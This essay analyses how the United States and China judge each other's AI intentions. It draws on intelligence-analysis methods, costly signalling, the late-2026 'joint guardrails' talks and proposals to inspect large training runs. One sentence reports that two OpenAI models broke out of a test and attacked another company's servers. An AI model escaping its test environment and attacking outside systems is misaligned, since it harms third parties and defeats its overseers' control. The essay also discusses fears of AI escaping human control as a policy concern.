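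It is unclear whether the essay speaks for China's leaders. Qiushi's editors would not have printed such a warning carelessly, and on 27 November the journal's website repeated the passage word for word. But the essay also quotes Xi several times, and his words are much milder. He speaks of huge opportunities and of challenges for governance, and asks countries to keep AI safe and controllable. The sentence about human survival is not his, so some readers take it as the journal's own view.

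The warning was also less sudden than it seemed. In July, after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test and attacked another company's servers, an article by Zhong Yan on the Qiushi website said that more and more people regarded loss of control as a real risk. It attributed the most dramatic warnings to foreigners such as Elon Musk. The November essay, which appeared in the printed journal, gave a similar warning as its own view. AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers were already preparing for some of these dangers. Diplomacy may also have played a part, since the essay appeared three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, although China's short record of the meeting adds little detail.

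Even if the essay reflects the leadership's views, it can support opposite conclusions. People who fear an intelligence explosion must think one is possible, and ChinaTalk's believer had already used Chinese worries about extinction as evidence of belief in AGI. But a government that believes in AGI might try to build it first or to stop anyone from building it, and the essay recommends neither. It urges governments to keep AI under human control while leaving industry room to experiment, and suggests they start by cooperating on less sensitive matters such as disaster relief and climate warnings. Most of the essay concerns the gap between rich and poor countries, slow international rule-making and foreign export controls. Only one sentence mentions an intelligence explosion, and a leadership convinced that one was near would probably have given it more space.

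On the evidence up to late 2026, the Chinese government is mainly pursuing AI adoption, while several leading Chinese companies are racing towards AGI with indirect state help. This resembles a hedge, but it may not be a deliberate one. A deliberate hedge would probably include preparations to expand the AGI effort quickly if it began to succeed, and the nearest public sign of these is the interest in very large clusters expressed in the plan.

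### Observations that would separate the explanations

ChinaTalk suggested in 2025 that it would be a sign of change if the government or major investors began to centralise resources radically while also changing their public tone. The table lists more specific observations based on this suggestion, along with others.

| Observation | Why it would be diagnostic | Seen by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
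| The state reserves a large share of the best chips for one or two AGI projects | Factories and cloud customers would lose compute, so a government focused on adoption would avoid it | No known case; the planned national network is for many users |
| The state merges rival laboratories or assigns them parts of one project | Companies racing one another would not choose this | No known case |
| Leading researchers stop publishing or move to closed sites | Companies guard some secrets, but they also publish to win staff and customers | No; laboratories discuss self-improvement openly |
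| Companies stop releasing their best models | A sprinting state would not want to hand its rivals its best work | Not generally, though Beijing has considered limits |
| Beijing takes every advanced foreign chip it can get | Only a government in a hurry would neglect its own chip industry | No; it limited imports of the H200 |
| Top leaders give AGI a deadline and a budget | This would commit scarce money, which general praise for AI does not | No; the Five-Year Plan speaks only of exploring it |

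Secrecy is the hardest of these to judge. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet show the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. But, as in the search for Soviet launch sites, a lack of signs means little unless outsiders could have noticed them. Outsiders can sometimes notice secrecy. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that American and British journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission, and correctly suspected a bomb project. Outsiders today would notice if the best researchers at DeepSeek or Zhipu stopped publishing. A small secret team using a few thousand chips might escape attention, but a sprint on the American scale would need far more chips than a state could easily hide.

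Open releases are easier to observe. Zhou Li's September essay on AI and world order notes that Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 all came out with open weights, so anyone can download and run them. One independent ranking of 189 models had placed Kimi K3 fourth, so the releases included at least one strong model. But open release also makes commercial sense for firms that are short of chips. They can attract users without paying to serve all of them, then charge for support and cloud services. A company that overtook its American rivals might stop releasing its models openly, also for commercial reasons, and the Five-Year Plan would allow it to.

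A government order to stop would therefore be stronger evidence than a company's own decision. Popa (2026), in *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*, reported in July that Beijing was considering restricting foreign access to China's best open models, while Tang Jie argued that openness made AI more secure. A ban limited to foreigners could be a response to American export controls or a way to protect Chinese companies from competitors. If the government also stopped Chinese firms from sharing their best models with one another's engineers and with domestic manufacturers, it would be sacrificing adoption, and a sprint would then be much more likely than the other explanations.

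## What Chinese analysts infer from American AI

Chinese analysts have the same difficulty inferring American intentions, although they have far more material to work with. American technology companies publish their accounts, Congress debates the defence budget in public, and newspapers report disputes between the Pentagon and its suppliers. Even so, they have made some of the mistakes about American AI that American agencies once made about Soviet missiles.

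### The American lead as Chinese specialists see it

CSET's *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities* (2020) examined 58 journal articles written between 2016 and 2020 by PLA officers, defence engineers and academics at leading Chinese universities. These writers worked on the technology or studied it closely, and CSET considered their articles a better guide to practice than high-level plans.

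Most of the Chinese analysts expected AI to improve the detection and targeting of enemy forces. They also feared that it would make nuclear deterrence less stable by encouraging miscalculation and weakening a country's ability to retaliate. The American systems that worried them most were the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, software that finds and exploits flaws in computer networks, and programs that train commanders or help them make decisions. They thought these might overwhelm China's air defences, expose its command systems or leave it too little time to respond to an attack.

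CSET found that the Chinese authors tended to overestimate American military AI. Some cited outdated or inaccurate projections of American spending and of how American forces would use AI weapons. CSET compares their worries to the missile gap, and in both cases analysts treated a forecast as an achievement. But historians know how many missiles the Soviet Union had, while CSET could check the Chinese claims only against public reporting. If the United States has impressive secret systems, the authors exaggerated less than they seemed to, though relying on an old spending projection is a mistake either way. The authors also often cited the American lead as a reason for China to invest more in military AI, an investment that would benefit many of them.

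Later studies confirm that Chinese specialists feel behind, but do not test whether the specialists exaggerate. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) read 130 articles from 2020 to 2022 and focused on 59 that discussed obstacles. Many of the Chinese writers thought the PLA trailed the American military and complained of poor data, inadequate sensors and weak testing. Because openly criticising the PLA can damage a career, Bresnick also counted recommendations as evidence of weakness. That is sensible, but it may overstate the writers' pessimism, since engineers also recommend improvements to things that already work.

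Zeng (2025), in *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, studied 140 articles published between 1988 and 2022. Ninety mentioned the United States, and the articles named it more often than all other countries combined. They focused mainly on catching up with America, and some described China as behind Israel and Russia too. The earliest, from 1988, already cited American progress as a reason for China to hurry. Scepticism was rare, but Zeng notes that people who write about military AI tend to be its advocates. Two authors warned in 2022 that reforms based on a vague understanding of AI could harm the PLA. Zeng and Bresnick used the same Chinese database for overlapping years, so their findings are not fully independent.

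### What the PLA saw in AlphaGo

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google's London-based company DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go. A year later it beat Ke Jie, China's best player, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen, and censors barred websites from showing the match live.

The PLA responded to Lee Sedol's defeat by AlphaGo with high-level seminars. Kania (2017) reports in *AlphaGo and Beyond* that PLA strategists took the result as proof that AI could handle analysis as complex as that required in war, and that some imagined battles too fast for human commanders to follow. An article on AlphaGo's military potential became the most cited of the 140 that Zeng studied. Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defence University, who co-wrote it, warned elsewhere that a country that fell behind in this kind of warfare might never recover, "because war may not give you time to catch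 up".

Xiao's *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI* (2025) applied synthetic control to more than 11,000 Chinese military publications. This method combines comparable series of data to estimate what would have happened without an event. Xiao found that AlphaGo's release led to a significant increase in PLA publications on AI. But the White House also published two reports on AI in 2016, and Chinese strategists were still studying the "Third Offset", a Pentagon strategy for keeping its lead through new technology. AlphaGo's effect is hard to separate statistically from the effects of the reports and the strategy.

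*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) quotes Xiao's finding that the PLA's researchers "viewed private firms' capabilities as an extension of state capabilities". The technical lesson they drew from AlphaGo was reasonable, although Go, unlike war, has fixed rules and lets both players see the whole board. Their political conclusion about private firms was weaker, because a British laboratory owned by an American company had built AlphaGo to play a game. Mirror-imaging may explain part of this. The PLA buys AI from hundreds of private companies, so its researchers could easily assume that American firms served their own state in the same way, much as Soviet officials assumed that the United States had secretly kept its biological weapons.

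### Whether the laboratories serve the state

The assumption did not fit Google well at the time. In 2018, after its employees protested, Google decided not to renew its contract for Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. Other companies continued the work.

The assumption fits better now. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. After the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, a version of Maven built by Palantir helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). The Next Web reported in June that the system had apparently been running Anthropic's Claude. An army can evidently use a company's model in a war without telling the company how. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said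 he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in a strike that killed children at a school.

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes these events. These events are good evidence that the government can block a company's product, but much weaker evidence that it chooses what the company builds.

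The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is hard to reconcile with state control. Amodei fell out publicly with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth over limits Anthropic wanted on military use of its technology. *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026) reports that in mid-July the Air Force ordered its contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons and control software by 1 September, then told them within a month to disregard the order for the time being. Officials at the National Security Agency (NSA) had argued that without Anthropic's Mythos model they would struggle to find and repair weaknesses in the Pentagon's systems. The NSA kept its access throughout and was testing whether Mythos could break into well-protected foreign networks.

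A Chinese analyst could take this episode as proof that the laboratories are independent, since an arm of the state would not argue with the defence secretary about how he may use its model. She could also point out that the NSA got the model anyway. Both observations are correct, because the first is about the company's intentions and the second is about the state's capability. The PLA's researchers were wrong to treat a laboratory's plans as Washington's. Their view is fairly accurate today as a warning about what the American government could obtain in a crisis, though it was premature in 2016.

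### Export controls and the language of dominance

Many Chinese commentators see American restrictions on chips and companies as an attempt to keep China down. In June 2026 the Pentagon expanded its list of "Chinese military companies" to 188 entities, adding Alibaba, Baidu and makers of electric cars and solar panels, among others. One reason it gave for listing a company was that the company took part in government programmes for promising manufacturers. Zhang Jie, a Chinese financial commentator, told the Russian state agency Sputnik that the United States had already turned its own civilian technology to military use, so it naturally expected Chinese firms to do the same. He was in effect accusing the Pentagon of mirror-imaging, although he accepted that civilian AI could quickly be put to military use in a war.

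His suspicion has some basis. The CSET study that found Chinese experts exaggerating American strength also recommended restricting the PLA's access to data, skilled people and advanced chips. American supporters of the controls generally say they are aimed at China's military. A Chinese reader who sees a solar-panel maker on a military list has reason to suspect a wider aim, though listing mainly stops a company from selling to the Pentagon.

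According to an analysis from the Harvard Kennedy School, the controls created an acute "sense of urgency" in China, and Chinese suppliers' share of the country's AI chip market rose from under 10% before the 2022 controls to nearly 50% three years later. This rise is hard to interpret, because a company that cannot buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei whatever it believes about American motives. Beijing's own limits on H200 imports are better evidence that Chinese leaders expect the restrictions to last.

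Some Chinese observers take American companies' enormous data centres as a sign that the project goes beyond ordinary business. The scholar Di, in *China's AI Strategy*, describes the United States as pursuing AI like a search for divine enlightenment, aiming for the "singularity", the moment when machines surpass people. Some Western specialists have a similar view. Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk told Thompson that people building AI in the West have been deeply shaped by the science fiction they read when young. Both descriptions fit the founders of AI companies better than they fit the government.

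American officials' statements can alarm Chinese analysts more than any building does. Matt Sheehan told Thompson that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said it would be "all over" if America lost AI to China, because a China with superintelligence could destroy American cyber and nuclear capabilities. Sheehan says nuclear specialists doubt this. But a Chinese planner who hears it from a cabinet member may conclude that Washington hopes to gain the same power over China.

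Patell and Guest show with a simple model why even modest suspicion could be dangerous. Suppose the United States is sure to acquire overwhelming power through AI. A rival that wants to minimise its expected losses would attack first if

p > c / V

where p is the probability that the United States would use that power against it, c is the cost of a preventive war, and V is the cost of being dominated. If domination would be ten times as bad as war, a probability above 10% is enough. The danger falls if the rival doubts that AI can confer such power. With an even chance that it can, the rival would attack only if p were above 20%. Real leaders don't calculate so neatly, and the numbers are invented, but the model explains why boasts of future dominance matter even when they are technically implausible.

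### Belief and public argument

Some of these statements are mainly attempts to persuade. *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (People's Daily Online, June 2026) used a Wired investigation to argue that American technology investors were paying to spread fear of China. In August, Huanqiu, the Chinese-language website of the Global Times, interviewed Wang Yiwei, a professor at Renmin University, about a former Pentagon official's warning that China might use AI as a weapon. Wang called this a thief crying "stop thief", saying that reports of American forces using AI models against Iran were already too numerous to count.

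The first article implies that companies manipulate the government for profit, while the second implies that the military has tied Silicon Valley to itself. Both could be partly true, but each article presents the version that suits its argument, so neither is a reliable guide to what Chinese leaders think.

The same caution applies to Beijing's rejection of the September 2026 call for slower development, which The Straits Times traced to Amodei, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. Thorbecke (2026) writes in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Beijing saw such calls as an attempt to hold China back. Within days, President Trump was asked whether the industry should slow down, and he said that America was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way. The Global Times itself published his answer in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk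 fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026). The president probably would not have contradicted the executives in public if they had been carrying out a government plan to restrain China. Beijing may still have believed there was such a plan, but it would have had reason to say so whether or not it believed it.

| Kind of Chinese evidence | Main audience | Value as evidence of sincere belief |
|---|---|---|
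| Articles in military and technical journals | Other specialists, and officials who fund them | Fairly high, though authors may exaggerate the American lead to win money and cannot criticise freely |
| Private conversations with foreigners | A visiting expert | Moderate, since officials can speak more frankly but know that the visitor may report them |
| Interviews and commentary in state media | The public at home or abroad | Low, since the outlet would publish much the same whether or not officials believed it |
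| Import limits and research spending | No particular audience | High, because mistakes are costly, though several beliefs may lead to the same decision |

Private conversations are the rarest evidence of what Chinese analysts think. For *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (CNAS, 2019), Gregory Allen made four trips to China, where he met senior diplomats, leaders of military AI research and company executives, and heard what some of them thought about AI arms races. Such conversations are useful mainly when they match what specialists write for one another. The claim that American warnings about AI are a trick appears mostly in material for the public, so it passes this test less well than the fear of falling behind America.

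### The same method applied to the United States

Suppose a Chinese analyst tries to infer Washington's plans from American spending on AI. Four American companies have announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, roughly 800 times the combined ceiling of the Pentagon's four contracts with AI laboratories. If she counts it all as a national effort, she will conclude that the United States is preparing for dominance on a scale no government has attempted. Most Americans would find this absurd, because they know the companies are spending to beat one another and sell services. The Pentagon's classified spending on AI is surely larger than those four contracts, but she cannot infer it from the companies' budgets.

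Satellite photographs would mislead a Chinese analyst in the same way. SpaceX, which owns the Colossus 2 data center, launches American military satellites, and its AI division supplies the Pentagon, so she might reasonably suspect the site has a military purpose. Yet a few weeks after Anthropic began using the site, the Air Force ordered its contractors to get rid of Anthropic's products.

Americans know about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon because both sides and the press discussed it. Chinese companies have much less freedom to disagree with their government in public, so the scarcity of public disputes in China is weak evidence that its companies and military want the same things. Tang Jie publicly argued for open models while Beijing was considering limits on them, which suggests that some disagreements exist.

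The Communist Party has more ways to direct a company than an American president does, so a large private data centre in China is somewhat better evidence of state plans than one in Tennessee. How much better depends on what the party tells companies to do. An analyst has to learn that from orders, contracts and people, because the building would be the same size whether or not the party had directed the company to build it.

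## Methods that could improve judgments of intention

American agencies misjudged Soviet plans for decades despite having able analysts and large budgets. Better methods might have helped, but political scientists disagree about whether one great power can ever know what another intends.

### Whether intentions can be known

Sebastian Rosato of the University of Notre Dame argued in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2015) that great powers cannot be confident about one another's present intentions, and even less so about future ones. Intentions exist only in leaders' minds, and leaders who mean harm have good reason to hide it. Other governments must rely on indirect evidence, such as a rival's ideology, its weapons and the treaties it signs. Rosato thinks states with very different aims could produce the same evidence, which implies that the likelihood ratios are all close to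 one. He therefore expects great powers to keep distrusting one another.

Charles Glaser, Andrew Kydd and others replied to the article in *International Security*, the journal that had published it. In Glaser's own theory, set out in *Rational Theory of International Politics* (2010), a government can sensibly cooperate without being certain of its rival's intentions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state loses 20 points by competing, whatever its rival wants, while by showing restraint it loses nothing if the rival is peaceful and 100 points if the rival is aggressive. Restraint is the better choice whenever the chance of an aggressive rival is below 20%. Evidence that lowers the chance from 30% to 15% should therefore change the state's policy, and it need only be about two and a half times as likely to come from a peaceful rival as from an aggressive one.

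The two sides also disagree about the end of the Cold War. In 1987 Gorbachev signed a treaty under which the Soviet Union scrapped about twice as many missiles as the United States, and the next year he announced large troop cuts. Kydd sees these steps as costly signals that reassured the West, while Rosato maintains that American officials remained uncertain. Both could be right, because an official can become much less afraid of a rival and still be unsure of its intentions. Rosato's argument is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to be certain, but it doesn't rule out that better evidence could help.

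Yoder (2026) argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that a state can reassure a rival, but that this is harder than convincing it of one's willingness to fight. A rising state may cooperate only because it is still weak, so its good behaviour reveals little about what it will do later. Reassuring gestures, such as giving up weapons, often leave a state exposed even if it is honest. Because peaceful states therefore hesitate to make them, an aggressive state can also hesitate without looking suspicious. Observers may also be unable to tell which issue a gesture concerns. If Beijing limited its military use of AI, Washington would not know whether the decision reflected Beijing's general aims or a low opinion of the technology.

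### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Heuer's main remedy for settling too early on one explanation is the analysis of competing hypotheses. An analyst lists the plausible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side. She then judges how well each item of evidence fits each explanation, and sets aside items that fit all of them equally. Heuer advises her to judge an explanation mainly by the evidence against it, since a lot of evidence can fit a wrong explanation. Finally, she checks which few items the result depends on and lists future events that would change it.

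A small matrix for the Chinese government's main aim in AI might look like this.

| Evidence | Reach AGI first, within a few years | Spread AI through the economy | Hedge between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Public money for AGI spread over small projects | Does not fit | Fits | Fits |
| Limits on imports of the H200 chip | Does not fit | Fits | Fits |
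| A Five-Year Plan that encourages "exploration" of routes to AGI | Does not fit | Does not fit | Fits |

The data centres fit every hypothesis, so they are left out of the comparison. Three of the remaining items count against a sprint, one against adoption and none against a hedge, so the hedge appears to be the best explanation.

That result partly reflects a weakness in the method, which favours vague explanations because they rarely conflict with any evidence. Bayes' rule penalises vagueness. Suppose the adoption explanation gives the last three items probabilities of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3, while the hedge explanation, which would be compatible with almost any policy, gives each 0.5. If the items are independent, their combined probability is 0.19 under adoption and 0.125 under the hedge. Adoption is then ahead by about three to two, even though one item counts against it.

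Agencies taught the technique widely, although researchers had done little to test it. In 2008 Paul Lehner and colleagues published an experiment in which 24 people investigated the causes of a real explosion on the battleship USS Iowa, using evidence they received in stages. The technique reduced confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, but only among participants with no experience of intelligence analysis.

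David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami tested it on working analysts in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018). One group had just learned the technique and used it, while colleagues from the same intake worked however they liked. Both groups judged the probability that a person belonged to each of four invented tribes. The researchers had specified how common various characteristics were in each tribe, so they could calculate the right answers. The trained group was better at recognising which information was useful, but the untrained group was slightly more accurate. In a related 2019 study of 50 analysts, Dhami, Ian Belton and Mandel found that the trained analysts skipped some of the steps, and found mixed evidence on confirmation bias. Martha Whitesmith's experiment, published the same year, found no significant reduction in that bias.

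These experiments gave participants the explanations to compare. The technique might still help analysts think of an explanation they would otherwise miss, as Western governments did with Biopreparat. It would probably have helped less with Iraq's aluminium tubes, because the CIA already knew of the rocket explanation and dismissed it.

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami got much better results from simple statistics. People who judge several explanations separately often give them probabilities that add up to more than 100%. For example, an analyst who gives three explanations 60%, 40% and 30% could scale them down to about 46%, 31% and 23%. The researchers corrected each analyst's judgments to add up to 100% and then averaged them across analysts, which reduced the average error by 61%. Averaging works best when people make different mistakes. It would have improved the bomber forecasts of 1955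 very little, because the agencies shared the assumption that caused the error.

### What forecasting records show

Intelligence analysts can be very good forecasters. *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014), by Mandel and Alan Barnes, compared 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports with what happened. The analysts were very good at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not, and senior analysts did better than junior ones. Their main fault was underconfidence, since the events they considered likely happened more often than they had predicted. They were most underconfident on the harder forecasts and on those that mattered most to policy.

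This record carries over only partly to judgments of intention. Researchers can score a forecast only if its outcome becomes clear, as it does for forecasts of elections or ceasefires. Nobody can look up whether Soviet leaders in 1976 believed they could win a nuclear war. Analysts who make many short-term forecasts also soon find out when they are wrong, but the forecasters of 1955 had to wait years to learn how many heavy bombers the Soviet Union would build. They had no earlier Soviet programme for heavy jet bombers to learn from.

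Agencies could narrow disagreements about a rival's intentions by asking analysts for dated predictions that follow from their beliefs. An analyst who thinks China is sprinting towards AGI might give a 40% chance that within a year Beijing will reserve a large share of its best chips for one project, while a sceptic might say 3%. A year later, one of them would have lost some credibility. Several rounds would show whose view of Chinese leaders better predicts their behaviour, though not what those leaders think.

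### Signals that cost something

A state that wants its rival to judge its intentions correctly can also supply better evidence of them. CSET's *Decoding Intentions* (2023) distinguishes four types of costly signal by when the state incurs the cost.

| Type | When the state pays | Example in AI | Whether an aggressive state would avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test and evaluate models | Only if others could detect a breach and punish it |
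| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever it does afterwards | Large investments in testing facilities | Probably not, because testing also improves weapons |
| Installment costs | Repeatedly in the future | Continuing checks on how data centres use AI chips | Often, because the checks could expose a secret programme |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but it can recover them over time | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret | Probably not, because it would want such models too |

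Suppose, with invented numbers, that being trusted is worth 20 to a peaceful state, which can then spend less on arms, and 70 to an aggressive one, which can also prepare an attack undisturbed. Any sunk cost high enough to deter the aggressive state would also deter the peaceful one. A penalty for breaking a promise works better because a peaceful state does not expect to incur it, but the penalty has to exceed what the aggressive state would gain by breaking its word.

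Patell and Guest discuss how the United States might convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, and why advanced AI could make this very difficult. A signal sent now may not bind a much stronger state later, which they call the power shift problem. If AI produced enormous economic growth, a fine that looks ruinous today could become trivial. Foreign governments usually punish a broken promise in later dealings, but a state with overwhelming power might have little need for those dealings. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary either, especially if the United States gained from it.

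The type shift problem is Jervis's point that a state with peaceful aims today may change them. Elections and promotions bring in new leaders, and leaders who stay can come to want more as they become able to get it. Both problems would apply equally to a Chinese promise.

Patell and Guest conclude that credible restraint would be hard to achieve if everyone knew the United States was about to gain such power, and would probably take technical breakthroughs as well as policy. One approach, which they call foreclosure guarantees, is to make it difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten a rival's survival even if it later wanted to. They also point out that real rivals would be less certain that such power was coming, and that a rival expecting to catch up would need reassurance only for a while. Even a modest signal of restraint might then prevent a war.

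### The "joint guardrails" of November 2026

President Trump's recent statements on AI safety and China are a useful test of these ideas. After a summit in Beijing in May 2026, he said he and Xi had discussed "standard guardrails". Gizmodo's *Trump Says He Discussed ‘Standard’ AI Safety Guardrails With Xi* noted that no such standard exists. On 24 September, before another meeting, he said he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Two days later, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two governments would begin regular talks by November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* added that the leaders had chosen "super intelligence" as their term for AI. By 2 October, Trump was rejecting calls to work with China on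 AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned there that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Trump then told NBC News that at least minimal guardrails would be a good thing. B.T.'s *Trump* (2026), a Danish report of the interview, says that when the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, he replied that they had not gone into definitions. The next day at the White House, he said that he and Xi had agreed to develop joint guardrails, according to the Russian state agency RIA Novosti. That is less than agreeing on the guardrails themselves.

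Treasury Secretary Bessent was more specific, saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But by 28 November neither government had explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

Of CSET's four types, the announcement comes closest to tying hands, but it is a weak example. An audience can punish a broken promise only if it can recognise the breach, and nobody has defined "major", "involved" or the guardrails themselves. An officer who approved a thousand targets from an AI-generated list would arguably be involved, but no foreign observer could see whether he had read the list. Keeping the promise also requires little of either side, since Xi was already calling for human control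 and few commanders want a machine to start a war without them. A government planning to gain a decisive military advantage from AI could have made the same announcement as one that feared an accident, so the likelihood ratio is close to one.

America's new restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres, may have been a better signal that week. They will cost American companies sales, so they are good evidence that Washington wants to keep its lead, but they do not show whether it wants the lead for defence, trade or domination. Bessent said that competition would not affect the agreement, and rivals can indeed compete over chips and still share an interest in avoiding an accidental war.

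Trump's statements also show a type shift on a small scale. He switched between opposing and favouring guardrails several times in two months, so a Chinese analyst would be unwise to infer the next ten years of American policy from any one statement. The announcement could still become informative if the two governments define a breach, agree to report accidents or let each other check something, because a state with a secret programme would rather avoid such obligations. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

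### Inspecting chips and training runs

Inspection could give each side evidence that does not depend on the other's word. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives the example of an agreement under which the United States and China would declare any training run above a certain amount of computation before starting it. Each would get a warning of what the other was about to do, and neither would have to stop developing AI.

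Such a run leaves several kinds of evidence. Data centres and their power supplies are visible, and the agreement could oblige their operators to keep tamper-evident logs. Chips might eventually produce a cryptographic record of how much work they had done without disclosing what the work was. A joint technical body would compare these records with lists of each country's chips and ask to visit a site if it found a discrepancy.

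Counting chips sets a limit on how fast anyone could cheat. Suppose the threshold were 10²⁶ operations. An H100 running at a third of its peak speed performs about 330 trillion operations a second, so 10,000 of them would take almost a year to reach the threshold and 100,000 would take about five weeks. Inspectors would have a reasonable chance of noticing either cluster. But *How to Catch a GPU* puts the upper limit for a secret cluster at around a million chips, and a million H100s could reach the threshold in less than four days. A reliable agreement would therefore need a much more complete record of chips than anyone has today.

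To establish that a training run had stayed below the threshold, inspectors might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are, and something about the model being trained. From the same information, they could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites work for the armed forces, and how a company trains its best models. Vaynman and Volpe identified this problem in technologies whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and which are deeply integrated into both the armed forces and the civilian economy. Daley proposes designing the monitoring to reveal as little as possible beyond whether a country has complied, and to let the inspected country check what information the inspectors take away. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but nobody has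 shown that this kind of monitoring would work against a determined government.

Better analysis may not solve the problem, because software that can detect a forbidden run in a set of records can also extract secrets from them. A government that fears this will hand over less information, which leaves its rival less certain and more inclined to demand access. Politicians who oppose an agreement can present any remaining doubt as proof that it cannot work. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check for underground nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish a test from an earthquake, and scientists could not determine how many inspections were enough. The treaty that followed did not cover underground tests.

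An agreement based on training runs would also need frequent revision. More efficient methods can produce a dangerous model from a run below the threshold, and some models improve without new training when they use more computation to answer a question. Inspectors would have to find a forbidden run before it ends, since a finished model is easy to copy.

### Agreements with a state that might cheat

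Dodge and Hochberg argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026) that Beijing wants AI arms control agreements because it "intends to cheat". They say American courts would make American companies obey the rules, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They add that China would gain if everyone else slowed down, because it is behind. They think inspection could not prevent cheating, because the same model can draft a legal brief and then a phishing campaign without any change that an inspector could see.

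The last point is right about finished models, and it is a good reason not to sign an agreement about how states use them. It is less convincing for large training runs, which need many chips and a lot of power for weeks. The evidence offered that Beijing intends to cheat comes largely from its conduct under trade agreements. That record justifies caution, but a government that evaded an agreement exposing its companies to competition might still keep one that protected it from a surprise.

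Supporters of verification can also answer that it is meant to make agreements possible between states that do not trust each other. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, go much further than Daley and propose halting dangerous advances altogether. They make verification central because they expect the parties to distrust one another. On this view, a suspicion that China would cheat is the reason to insist on inspectors, and the important question is how much China could gain before inspectors caught it. The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention on a huge scale, but that treaty had no inspections.

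This reply does not fully answer the objection about unequal enforcement. In Daley's example, each country's own laws would require its companies to keep the records, so a government willing to falsify them would have an advantage until the chips could produce trustworthy records. Inspection also would not help if one side believed that a short lead would bring permanent dominance, because that side would not want to give warning.

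The negotiations would provide some evidence of intention. A state with a secret crash programme would find it hard to let inspectors into its largest data centres for years, so a state that did so would be less likely to have one. A refusal would be more ambiguous, since a government with peaceful plans might also refuse if it thought the inspectors were spies.
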